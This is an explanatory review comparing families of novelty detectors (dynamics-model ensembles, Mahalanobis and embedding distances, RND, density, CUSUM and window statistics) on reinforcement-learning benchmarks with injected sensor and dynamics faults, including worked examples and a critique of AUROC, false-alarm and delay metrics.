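# How detector families compare on reinforcement learning benchmarks with injected shifts

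## How detectors are tested on injected shifts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. At each timestep $t$, the agent reads a state $s_t$ (for a walking robot, this might be joint angles and speeds), takes an action $a_t$ and reaches a next state $s_{t+1}$. These three together form a transition. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. The environment's dynamics are the rule that maps a state and an action to the next state.

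A policy returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. When a sensor slips out of calibration or a motor weakens, the policy keeps issuing commands, and nothing in them indicates that they may be unreliable. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, argued that a reliable agent should therefore raise an alert when it meets a situation it has never seen and has not learned to handle. A novelty detector is a second program that runs beside the policy and computes a score at each timestep, with higher scores meaning less similarity to training. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a fallback. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving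 car parking at the roadside, and Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, mention deferring the decision or reverting to a safe controller.

The benefit of a timely alarm depends on that fallback. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then doubled the box's sides, made it twenty times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, put it near the edge of the table, or set it sliding. Depending on the change, the arm dropped the object dangerously in up to 68 of 100 episodes. The researchers replayed each of those episodes, freezing the arm a step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened. Freezing early enough would have prevented 124 of 130 dangerous drops across four of the five changes, but only 27 of 68 with the sliding box. The required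 lead averaged between 10 and 20 timesteps. These figures are upper limits because they assume an alarm at exactly the right moment. A novelty detector also measures unfamiliarity, and many unfamiliar situations are harmless. With the heavy box, for example, the arm still finished its task in 82 of 100 episodes.

Some detectors learn the environment's dynamics and check transitions against them. Others measure how far a state, or the policy network's internal representation of it, lies from the training data. A third group uses novelty signals originally built to make agents explore, and the simplest detectors only track averages or densities. Researchers who introduce a detector tend to pick faults that suit it, so the informative comparisons test several detectors on the same fault.

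### The test, step by step

Researchers rarely have recordings of the faults an agent will meet, so they create faults for testing. An injected shift is a deliberate change to the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's dynamics, and the timestep at which it starts is the onset. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory shifts from dynamics shifts. A sensory shift changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics, as when dust settles on a camera lens. A dynamics shift changes how the environment moves from one state to the next. Altered gravity is the usual example, but actuator faults also count, because the same command now has a different effect. Nasvytis and colleagues call a dynamics shift a "semantic anomaly", a term they adapted from image classification. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant and colleagues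 (2025) define an event as out of distribution when the probabilities of the next state, given the state and the action, have changed.

The benchmark that Mittag and colleagues built is a convenient one to walk through.

1. Train a policy, then freeze it. They used LunarLander, a small simulation in which an agent with eight state readings and four engine commands lands a spacecraft. Training ran for 210,000 timesteps and reached the level that counts as solved, and the network stayed fixed from then on.
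2. Run the frozen policy in the unmodified simulator and record clean episodes. They recorded thirty, of at most 500 timesteps each.
3. Fit every detector to those same recordings. No detector trains on a fault, because in deployment nobody knows the fault beforehand.
4. Record new episodes with a shift that begins at a known onset. Here it began at step 166 and stayed on, in twenty episodes for each of nine shifts.
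5. Let every detector score every timestep, and label the timesteps from the onset onward as shifted.
6. Compute how well the scores separate shifted timesteps from clean ones, and how long after the onset the first alarm comes.

The general procedure is older than this benchmark. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics In RL* (2021), Danesh and Fern already judged detectors by the area under a ranking curve, detection delay and false-alarm rate. Studies differ mostly in the details of the steps, which matter more than one might expect.

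*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a follow-up on six environments that used four separate sets of clean episodes for each policy: 30 episodes for fitting the detectors, 20 for estimating how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 for setting the alarm threshold and 20 for testing. The sets were kept separate because a learned model fits its training data better than fresh data. A threshold based on the fitting episodes would be too low, and the detector would raise alarms over ordinary behaviour.

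OOD-RL-Bench injects five of its nine shifts by editing finished recordings. It adds noise to the readings, sets some of them to zero, shuffles coordinates across time, displaces the whole distribution, or substitutes readings from a few steps earlier. The other four act on the simulator while the policy is running: an actuator that sticks, a constant scaling of every change in state, the same scaling applied only when the agent fires its main engine, and a scaling that ramps up over 200 steps. Mittag and colleagues give a good reason for running these live. Editing a finished recording can't reproduce an actuator fault, because the policy would have reacted to the fault's effects and changed the rest of the episode.

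The same argument counts somewhat against sensor faults edited into recordings, though. When a real sensor breaks, the policy acts on the bad readings and may steer somewhere it would never otherwise have gone. An edited recording doesn't capture the policy's reaction. Nasvytis and colleagues added their sensor noise before the agent received the observation, so the policy does react in their tests.

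Each shift also has a severity, or size, which can't be compared across shifts. OOD-RL-Bench measures severity from 0 to 1 for every shift, but 0.5 means a 40% chance that a given reading drops to zero under one shift, a five-step delay under another, and a 75% increase in every change of state under the constant scaling. A claim that a detector handles severity 0.5 is therefore meaningful only if it names the shift.

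Finally, studies differ in which clean timesteps they compare with the shifted ones. Nasvytis and colleagues started each shift at a random point in an episode and compared the timesteps after that point with those before it. Mittag and colleagues mainly compared the shifted timesteps with the same timesteps in a clean run that had the same seed (a matched-time comparison).

### What each family computes

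A learned dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An ensemble is a group of such models, each fitted to a different random resample of the clean transitions. An ensemble yields two scores, and "the ensemble detector" can refer to a detector that uses either one.

The first score is prediction error. PEDM, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known version. Each of its $M$ models outputs a Gaussian distribution over next states instead of a single guess. The detector draws $K$ samples from each, and in the form that OOD-RL-Bench uses, the score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample:

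$$z_t = \min_{i \le M,\; j \le K}\left\| s_{t+1} - y_{ij} \right\|^2,$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th next state drawn from model $i$ for the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

Taking the nearest sample makes the score tolerant of ordinary randomness. Where clean transitions vary widely, the samples do too, and one of them will probably land close to the actual outcome. Treating a large miss as a sign of change relies on the models having learned the clean dynamics well. Mittag and colleagues point out in the follow-up that a large miss may also come from a transition that was always hard to predict, or from a model too small for the task.

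Ensemble disagreement is the other score. It is the spread of the models' predictions $q_1, \dots, q_M$ around their own average $\bar{q}$:

$$z_t = \frac{\| q_1 - \bar{q} \|^2 + \dots + \| q_M - \bar{q} \|^2}{M}.$$

The observed next state does not appear anywhere in this formula. Disagreement depends on the state and the action alone, and one could compute it before the environment had moved. It rests on the assumption that models fitted to the same data agree where the data were plentiful and drift apart where they were thin. (The follow-up uses a standard deviation for each coordinate in place of the variance. The difference is cosmetic for present purposes.)

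Distance scores drop the dynamics and ask how far a point lies from the clean data. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the clean mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu).$$

For a single reading, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several readings, it also accounts for their correlations, so a forward tilt may be normal at high speed but unusual at rest. The term $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. Applied to raw states, this is a simple statistical baseline, and it works best when the clean data form one roughly elliptical cloud.

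An embedding-distance score applies the same formula to features inside a network. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the features $f(s)$ come from the policy network's second-to-last layer. The method groups clean states by the action that the policy chose, estimates a mean and a covariance for each action $c$, and scores a new state by its distance to the nearest group:

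$$M(s) = \min_c \left(f(s)-\hat{\mu}_c\right)^\top \hat{\Sigma}_c^{-1} \left(f(s)-\hat{\mu}_c\right).$$

If the features within each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the distance to a state's own group follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. Zhang and colleagues use that distribution to set their alarm threshold. Since the score is the minimum distance over all groups, it is never larger than the distance to the right group, so the threshold tends to give too few alarms. The method depends on the Gaussian assumption and on the policy's features, which training shaped for choosing actions. Those features may well discard a reading that never mattered during training, and a fault in that reading would then not change the score.

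Exploration-bonus scores come from a different problem. An agent that rarely finds a reward learns faster if it also earns a bonus for reaching new states. The method from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, known as RND, fixes one network $f$ at random weights and trains a second network $\hat{f}$ to copy its outputs on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the copying error,

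$$i_t = \left\| \hat{f}(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2,$$

which should be small on familiar states and larger on strange ones. An obvious objection is that a good enough copier would match the random network everywhere, and the error would vanish on new states too. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the copier mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on fresh images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew. So ordinary training does leave a usable gap, at least there.

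The random network is a fixed function, so RND error does not rise merely because the environment is noisy. Burda and colleagues wanted this property because an agent that earns a bonus for failed forecasts can end up watching a television that shows only static. The drawback is that RND scores the new state on its own instead of forecasting it from a state and an action.

RND is closely related to ensemble disagreement, even though the two scores are computed differently. Burda and colleagues argued informally that the copying error resembles the variance of an ensemble. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) later proved that, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, the expected RND error at any input equals the variance of a deep ensemble at that input. Real networks are finite, so the two scores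 can rank inputs differently in practice.

The remaining baselines need little or no learning. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of $n$ clean points $x_i$ and adds the bumps up,

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{B\big((x-x_1)/h\big) + \dots + B\big((x-x_n)/h\big)}{n\,h^d},$$

where $B$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ its width and $d$ the number of readings. The score is the negative logarithm of $\hat{p}$. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it copes with clean data that form several clumps. It copes badly with many readings, because the clean points then lie too far apart to fill the space.

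The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of some statistic $e_t$ in excess of its clean average $\nu$ plus a slack $k$:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

On clean data, the slack pulls CUSUM's running total back towards zero, while a small excess that persists keeps adding up. CUSUM therefore suits lasting shifts better than single odd timesteps. Users must still choose which statistic it sums, and that choice can matter more than the summing.

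Window-statistic detectors summarise the last few timesteps by their averages, spreads and step-to-step differences, and compare the summary with those of clean windows. They rely on faults changing the temporal pattern. DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, is an elaborate example. It extracts a large set of features from each reading over ten timesteps and passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that separate after few splits as anomalies. A variant, DEXTER+C, runs a CUSUM over the anomaly scores.

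### One actuator fault, worked through every family

Suppose an agent moves along a line. In clean episodes its position $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every model in the ensemble has learned the rule $x' = x + 0.5a$, and the prediction errors, or residuals, have a standard deviation of 0.1. A fault then doubles the actuator's gain, so the true rule becomes $x' = x + a$. (The constant scaling in OOD-RL-Bench has the same effect at a severity of two thirds.) At $x = 0.2$ the agent commands $a = 1$. The models predict 0.7, but the agent observes 1.2.

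The forecast is off by 0.5, which is five standard deviations of the residual. If residuals are Gaussian, the forecast would be off by that much on a clean transition about once in 1.7 million timesteps. The position is not unusual, since about 23% of clean positions lie further from the centre than 1.2. The table shows how this affects the scores, with 50 samples for PEDM and three ensemble members that predict 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71.

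| Score | Inputs | If the agent lands at 0.7 (no fault) | If it lands at 1.2 (fault) | Level that 95% of clean timesteps stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in residual standard deviations | $x$, $a$, $x'$ | 0 | 5 | 1.96 |
| PEDM, nearest of 50 samples | $x$, $a$, $x'$ | about 0.00001 | about 0.08 | about 0.0004 |
| Ensemble disagreement | $x$, $a$ | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | depends on the models |
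| Squared Mahalanobis distance of the position | $x'$ | 0.49 | 1.44 | 3.84 |
| Negative log density of the position | $x'$ | 1.16 | 1.64 | 2.84 |

Disagreement is the same with and without the fault because it depends only on $x$ and $a$, which have not changed. The two position scores rise but stay well inside their normal range. RND error and embedding distance also stay low, because both depend only on the new position and the training data contain many positions near 1.2. Of these scores, only those that compare a forecast with the observed next state detect the fault immediately.

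Mahalanobis distance can catch a gain fault if its input is the whole transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ instead of the state, an option that Mittag and colleagues note. If position, action and next position are jointly Gaussian, the squared distance is the sum of one part for the position, one for the action given the position, and one for the residual. The residual's part is $5^2 = 25$ here, far above the 95% level of 7.8 for three readings. With this input, the simple baseline amounts to a linear dynamics model with a prediction-error score.

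The recorded action matters in the same way. In the follow-up's actuator faults, the log holds the action the policy commanded, and the detectors never receive the action the machine executed. Doubling the gain has the same effect as executing $a = 2$ when the command was 1. A detector with access to the executed action would predict $0.2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.2$ and detect no shift.

CUSUM and window statistics need more than one timestep to detect a fault. On clean data, the absolute residual averages 0.8 standard deviations. If CUSUM tracks this residual with a slack of 0.5, each faulty timestep with $a = 1$ adds $5 - 0.8 - 0.5 = 3.7$, and three bring the total to 11.1. If it tracks the position instead, the step to 1.2 adds only 0.7. A window of ten timesteps does worse at first. After one faulty timestep, it contains nine steps of length 0.5 and one of length 1.0, and no sensible threshold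 would flag their average of 0.55. After ten faulty timesteps, the average step length has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0.

The size of the miss also depends on the agent's action, since it equals $0.5a$. At $a = 0.2$ the miss is one standard deviation, which is ordinary, and when the agent stands still the miss is zero, so the shift can't be detected. Every timestep after the onset is still labeled "shifted", so even a perfect dynamics model will lose points on timesteps with little or no action.

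Whether the other scores ever rise depends on where the policy takes the agent next. Suppose that it steers back towards 0 and corrects hard, with $a = -2.2x$. Under the clean rule this multiplies the position by $-0.1$ each timestep, which brings the agent home almost immediately. With the doubled gain the factor is $-1.2$, and the agent swings wider and wider: $-1.44$, then 1.73, then $-2.07$. On that third step the squared distance reaches 4.3 and crosses its 95% level. Three steps later the position is 3.6, where clean data were scarce, and RND error, embedding distance and disagreement should all be up as well. (Disagreement may rise sooner, since it also takes the action as input and such large commands may have been rare.)

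With a gentler policy, $a = -x$, the result reverses. The clean agent halves its distance to 0 each timestep, while the faulty one reaches 0 in a single step. The fault therefore makes the agent better at its task, and the position scores fall below their clean values because the agent stays closer to the centre than in a clean run. Prediction error spikes once, during that step, and then subsides because the agent has nothing left to correct.

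A sensor fault can reverse this pattern. Suppose the position sensor starts reading 4 units too high while the actuator works normally. The first faulty reading differs from the forecast by 40 standard deviations. After that, both readings in each transition have the same offset, so it cancels. For example, a command of $a = 1$ from a reading of 4.7 should lead to a reading of 5.2, and it does. Prediction error returns to normal as long as the model extrapolates the rule correctly that far, which a neural network may not do. The position scores stay extremely high for the rest of the episode.

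The robot-arm experiment shows a roughly similar contrast. Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with a nearest-neighbour distance on raw states. For the heavy box, a dynamics shift, PEDM flagged 43% of the dangerous drops early enough to prevent them, against 10% for the state distance. For the box near the edge of the table, which left the physics unchanged, the state distance flagged 92% in time and PEDM 75%, though this comparison rests on only a dozen dangerous episodes. Across the two changes, both detectors had false alarm rates between 40% and 86%.

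### From scores to AUROC, false alarms and delay

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random shifted timestep scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose the shifted timesteps score 2, 5 and 6 and the clean ones score 1, 3 and 4. The 2 exceeds only the 1, while the 5 and the 6 each exceed all three clean scores. The shifted score is therefore higher in seven of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is $7/9$, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

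An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Values below 0.5 are possible and informative, as with the gentle policy above, where a position score would rank faulty timesteps as more normal than clean ones. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare detectors whose scores come in different units. For the same reason, it involves no threshold and does not measure how often an alarm would go off.

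FPR at 95% TPR comes closer to that. It is the share of clean timesteps that a detector flags (the false-positive rate, or FPR) when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the shifted timesteps (the true-positive rate, or TPR). Lower is better, and a detector that guesses gets 0.95. With only three shifted scores, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 2, which also flags the clean scores 3 and 4. A detector with a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.78 thus raises a false alarm on two of the three clean timesteps because one shifted timestep scored low. Detectors tend to do badly on this measure when a fault shows only intermittently, like the gain fault, which has little effect when actions are small.

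No one could set this threshold in deployment, since finding it requires the shifted scores, so a working detector has to take its threshold from clean data. Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile of clean calibration scores in the follow-up, and Haider and colleagues used the 99th percentile with the robot arm. Over a clean episode of 500 timesteps, the 95th percentile gives about 25 false alarms and the 99th about 5.

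Detection delay is the number of timesteps from the onset to the first alarm under such a threshold, so it depends heavily on how strict the threshold is. Evaluations usually assign the longest possible delay, which is 334 in OOD-RL-Bench, to episodes that end without an alarm. This can make the mean misleading. If a detector fires after 10 timesteps in half of the episodes and never in the other half, its mean delay is 172, even though no episode has a delay close to that. Delay can also make a poor detector look good, because OOD-RL-Bench counts the first alarm after the onset even if the detector was already firing beforehand. A detector that raises an alarm at every timestep therefore gets a perfect delay of zero.

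## Early comparisons on changed physics and corrupted sensors

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published four comparisons of detectors on simulated tasks. In three of them, the researchers had designed one of the detectors they tested. Two comparisons measured how uncertain the agent's own network was, and the other two used a separate model trained to predict the agent's next observation. Ensembles did well in all four, but the networks in those ensembles estimated different things.

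### Uncertainty about the value of an action

Many agents choose actions with a value network, which estimates the total reward to expect after a given action in a given state. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) proposed UBOOD, a detector whose score is the variance of several estimates of the same value. It relies on the premise that these estimates should converge in situations the agent has trained on and stay apart elsewhere.

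The comparison covered three ways of getting several estimates. A bootstrap network has ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers, and each head trains on a random sample of about 70% of the data or, in another version, on all of it. A second design adds the output of a fixed, untrained network to every head as a random starting guess that training has to correct. Concrete dropout uses one network with a single output and switches off a random subset of its units on each pass, so running the same input through it 40 or 80 times gives that many estimates.

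The agents trained for 10,000 episodes in each of two environments. One was a 12 by 4 grid where the agent starts on the left and walks to a goal on the right. The other was LunarLander with the landing pad in the upper left. The researchers then moved the start and the goal across the grid in steps, or the pad towards the lower right, and recorded 30 episodes per setting. The agents faced layouts they had not trained on, but the physics stayed the same and every sensor reading was correct, so these were neither dynamics shifts nor sensory shifts.

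Sedlmeier and colleagues reported F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of shifted samples caught). On the grid, the two bootstrap designs scored between 0.67 in the mildest setting and 0.96 in the most altered one. On LunarLander, the design with the fixed random network had the best result, 0.90. Concrete dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74 on the grid and between 0.28 and 0.48 on LunarLander, and its scores did not improve as the changes grew. Sedlmeier and colleagues gave no measure of spread for the scores.

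The low end of the bootstrap range is less impressive given that a detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of 0.67 when there are equal numbers of clean and shifted samples (precision 0.5, recall 1). Labeling may partly explain the low scores. In the mildest grid setting, four of the five goal columns had also been goal columns in training, so many of the states labeled novel were probably familiar. Haider and colleagues later warned in the robot-arm study that standard evaluations can mislead, depending on what counts as unknown.

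F1 also depends on the threshold, which Sedlmeier and colleagues set one standard deviation above the mean uncertainty on the training data. A badly placed threshold can give a usable score a low F1. With concrete dropout, however, the problem seems to have been the score itself. As training on the grid went on, the bootstrap network's average uncertainty in the most altered layout diverged from its uncertainty in the training layout, but concrete dropout's never did.

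Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested uncertainty methods on changed physics and corrupted sensors. They altered physical parameters such as gravity in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum, where it swings a pendulum upright. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images the agent received. They compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole units. They developed no detector of their own, as Chobanov (2023) points out in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so this is the only early comparison in which the researchers were not testing their own method against others.

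Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran five trials per setting and concluded that ensembles detected best and varied least. However, dropout beat the ensembles on Pendulum, and DropConnect was about level with them on noisy Pong images. They also often reported results on different shifts for different methods, so part of the comparison is not like for like. The finding that ensembles varied least is weak for any single setting, because five trials give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If results are roughly Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

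Mixed results on changed physics are what one would expect, because this kind of score, like disagreement among dynamics models, ignores the observed next state. Altered gravity can raise it only by taking the agent somewhere unusual. A pendulum swings through most angles and speeds during training anyway, so stronger gravity may produce few states that are new to the agent. (That would explain a weak ensemble, but not why dropout did better.)

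### Errors in predicting the next observation

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used prediction error instead. Their detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), trains one network per sensor reading. Each network has a memory of earlier observations and produces random samples of the next value instead of a single forecast. Each member of a five-member ensemble draws eight samples, and the score is the average absolute distance between those 40 samples and the actual observation, whereas PEDM uses only the nearest sample. RIQN does not receive the agent's action, so it has to infer the action's usual effect from past observations, which is feasible as long as the policy stays fixed.

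RIQN was compared with three simpler detectors. The first was a variant with "mean sampling", which averages the samples at each step before forecasting the next. The second was a plain recurrent network that gives a single forecast. The third was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and takes a fixed window of recent observations as input. All four compute their scores from prediction errors, so the comparison covered only one detector family.

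The test suite was much larger than its predecessors, with seven environments and eight faults in each. The environments ranged from CartPole, which has four sensor readings, to Ant, a four-legged robot with 28. Four of the faults corrupted at most 20% of the sensors by adding noise, miscalibrating them, making them drift slowly, or fixing them at zero. The other four changed the dynamics by adding wind from the left, adding wind from the right, changing gravity, or altering body parts and engines. Each fault began at a random timestep while the policy was running, so the policy reacted to it.

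For every environment, Danesh and Fern trained the detectors on 10,000 clean runs and tested them on 1,000 runs per fault. They chose faults mild enough that the agent would not fall or crash soon after onset, since a crash is trivial to detect. The faults still reduced performance. For example, changing gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5 cut the one-legged Hopper's average reward from 2,678 to 1,474.

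The table gives their AUROC for one-step forecasts, averaged over the four faults in each group. The bottom row is the plain average of the rows above.

| Environment | Sensor faults: RIQN | Mean sampling | Plain recurrent | Random forest | Dynamics shifts: RIQN | Mean sampling | Plain recurrent | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
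| CartPole | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
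| Average | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Dynamics shifts were clearly harder than sensor faults for the three neural predictors. The simple methods came close to RIQN in several cases. The plain recurrent network matched RIQN on Acrobot and Ant under sensor faults, and on Acrobot and HalfCheetah under dynamics shifts. The random forest did badly on most sensor faults, but on dynamics shifts it came within 0.03 of RIQN on Acrobot and slightly beat the plain recurrent network in five of the seven environments.

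The Walker2D row is unusual and may well be a misprint. As printed, it shows RIQN failing on sensor faults while a random forest was almost perfect. In reverse order, its four sensor values are 1.00, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.74, which fits the pattern of nearly every other row. The random forest also scored only 0.78 on HalfCheetah, which had the same noise, miscalibration and drift settings. Danesh and Fern state that plain RIQN did best overall, followed by mean sampling. That ranking holds if the row is reversed, but with the row as printed, mean sampling comes out slightly ahead. Walker2D is therefore poor evidence that simple predictors can beat RIQN on sensor faults.

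RIQN and its mean-sampling variant also differ unexpectedly, by 0.10 on LunarLander's sensor faults and by 0.07 on Walker2D's dynamics shifts. As Danesh and Fern describe them, the two methods should be the same for one-step forecasts, because averaging matters only when one forecast feeds into the next. Either the implementations differed in some undescribed way or the differences come from chance in training and sampling. If it was chance, RIQN's average lead of 0.05 over the plain recurrent network on dynamics shifts is weak evidence that RIQN is the better detector, since Danesh and Fern gave no spread for these scores.

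They computed each AUROC within a run, comparing timesteps before and after the onset, and then averaged over runs. Mittag and colleagues later objected that a learned model's errors tend to rise late in an episode even without a fault, so AUROCs computed this way partly reflect that trend. The rival detectors all used prediction error and probably benefited somewhat from the trend too, so the ranking may be more reliable than the absolute values.

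For alarms, Danesh and Fern passed the scores through CUSUM. False alarms occurred on 7% to 20% of clean timesteps, depending on the model and the environment, and they considered this too high for practical use. After a dynamics shift, RIQN's first alarm came 2.6 to 6.7 timesteps after the onset on average. Frequent false alarms help here: a detector that fired at random on 10% of timesteps would raise its first alarm about nine steps after the onset. On Ant's dynamics shifts, the random forest had a false-alarm rate of 15% and a delay of 8.0 steps, while random firing at that rate would average 5.7. (False alarms from CUSUM probably come in clusters, so the calculation is rough.)

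Further tests varied the design of RIQN. Using five models instead of one raised its one-step AUROC in every environment, by 0.03 to 0.08. Replacing the memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered AUROC by 0.11 on Acrobot and 0.07 on Ant. Forecasting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved detection of slow sensor drift but worsened detection of sensors stuck at zero.

Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM two years later. They considered the existing benchmarks too few and too simple, so they also proposed new scenarios, and they reported that PEDM outperformed baselines from related fields. Nasvytis and colleagues describe the experiments in more detail. The new scenarios modified CartPole, HalfCheetah and two robot-arm tasks, Pusher and Reacher, for example by changing gravity or by multiplying the velocity of all body parts by a constant. Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with RIQN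 and several other models by AUROC. PEDM came first on almost all of the new dynamics shifts, where RIQN did much worse. PEDM and RIQN tied for first on the suite from Danesh and Fern.

RIQN tied for the lead on its own designers' suite but fell well behind on the suite built by PEDM's designers. This may have causes other than designers favoring their own detectors. PEDM receives the agent's action, which should help when a fault changes what an action does. Nasvytis and colleagues describe the older suite as a test of observation faults, although half of its faults change the dynamics. If the tie rests mainly on sensor faults, it may also reflect a ceiling, because RIQN had already reached 0.98 or more on those faults in six of the seven environments, leaving little room for any detector to beat it.

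### Why these results do not rank the families

Comparisons like these can show that a method works on certain shifts. PEDM detects altered gravity in simulated robots, RIQN detects a miscalibrated joint sensor, and bootstrap uncertainty rises when a goal moves far enough. These results are useful, but they can't be used to rank detector families, because Sedlmeier and colleagues tested only value uncertainty and Danesh and Fern tested only prediction error.

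Neither of those two comparisons included a simple statistical baseline, and neither did the one by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro. This matters most for the near-perfect results. Four of Acrobot's six readings are sines and cosines of joint angles, which must lie between −1 and 1. Danesh and Fern added noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 to Acrobot's sensors. If the noisy reading is one of those four, roughly three quarters of its corrupted values fall outside that range, and a range check, which needs no learning, would catch them. RIQN's perfect score on Acrobot's sensor faults may therefore only show that the test was easy.

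Tuning is harder to judge from outside. Designers know their own detector well and want it to do well, but they may run a rival's detector on default settings. When Danesh and Fern removed RIQN's memory, they tried to recover the lost performance by varying the settings, failed, and acknowledged that other designs without recurrence might still do better. The same doubt applies to the poor results Haider and colleagues got with RIQN. Small choices can have large effects. In image classification, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that varying details of the classifier's architecture was enough to make detection scores unstable.

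Danesh and Fern used 1,000 test runs per fault, but all the runs in an environment came from a single trained policy. The large number of runs makes the average for that agent quite precise, but the detectors might compare differently on an agent trained with a different seed. Sedlmeier and colleagues' study, which used 30 episodes per setting, has a similar limit.

The comparisons from these years produced two separate findings in favor of ensembles. Sedlmeier et al. and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro both found that an ensemble is usually a better source of uncertainty than dropout. Danesh and Fern found that five forecasting models give a better prediction error than one, and PEDM builds on the same kind of ensemble. None of these three comparisons compared an ensemble of value networks with an ensemble of dynamics models.

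Chobanov gives the example of a small grid world where the agent has visited every state during training. A fault that changes where a move leads would then produce a prediction error, but it would not cause an ensemble of value networks to disagree.

Both findings also come from fairly easy tests. Chobanov observed that earlier work on changed dynamics had used deterministic environments without background noise, where a good model's errors are small under normal conditions and almost any change stands out. Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the injected faults were too simple because they were either noise drawn independently at each timestep or a constant change such as new gravity, whereas dust on a lens causes systematic errors over many readings. This objection is only partly fair to Danesh and Fern, whose miscalibrated, drifting and dead sensors all produce lasting errors. But their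 tests included no random noise that was correlated over time, and Nasvytis and colleagues expected prediction-error detectors to miss such noise because it may barely alter the transitions.

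## Comparisons on correlated noise and learned transition models

Nasvytis and colleagues built a benchmark to address their objection to the older noise tests. The agent receives noise of constant size from the first timestep of every episode. When the shift begins, only the noise's correlation over time changes, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting that noise has appeared or grown.

### Noise that keeps its size

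The noise follows an autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted copy of an earlier value plus a fresh random term $\varepsilon_t$:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Before the onset, the weight $\phi$ is zero, so the noise is uncorrelated over time. After it, the noise has either 1-step ($k = 1$) or 2-step ($k = 2$) correlation. The researchers' illustrations use a weight of 0.95. At that weight, 1-step noise drifts slowly, and 2-step noise alternates between two unrelated drifting sequences, one on even timesteps and one on odd.

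The noise stays the same size only if the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks at the onset. Otherwise, 1-step noise with a weight of 0.95 would grow to 3.2 times its former size. The results suggest that the spread did shrink. In the simplest test, the agent observes only the noise. If that noise had tripled, a detector that measured only distance from the mean would have reached an AUROC of about 0.81. PEDM should have detected such a change too, but it scored 0.51 and 0.50.

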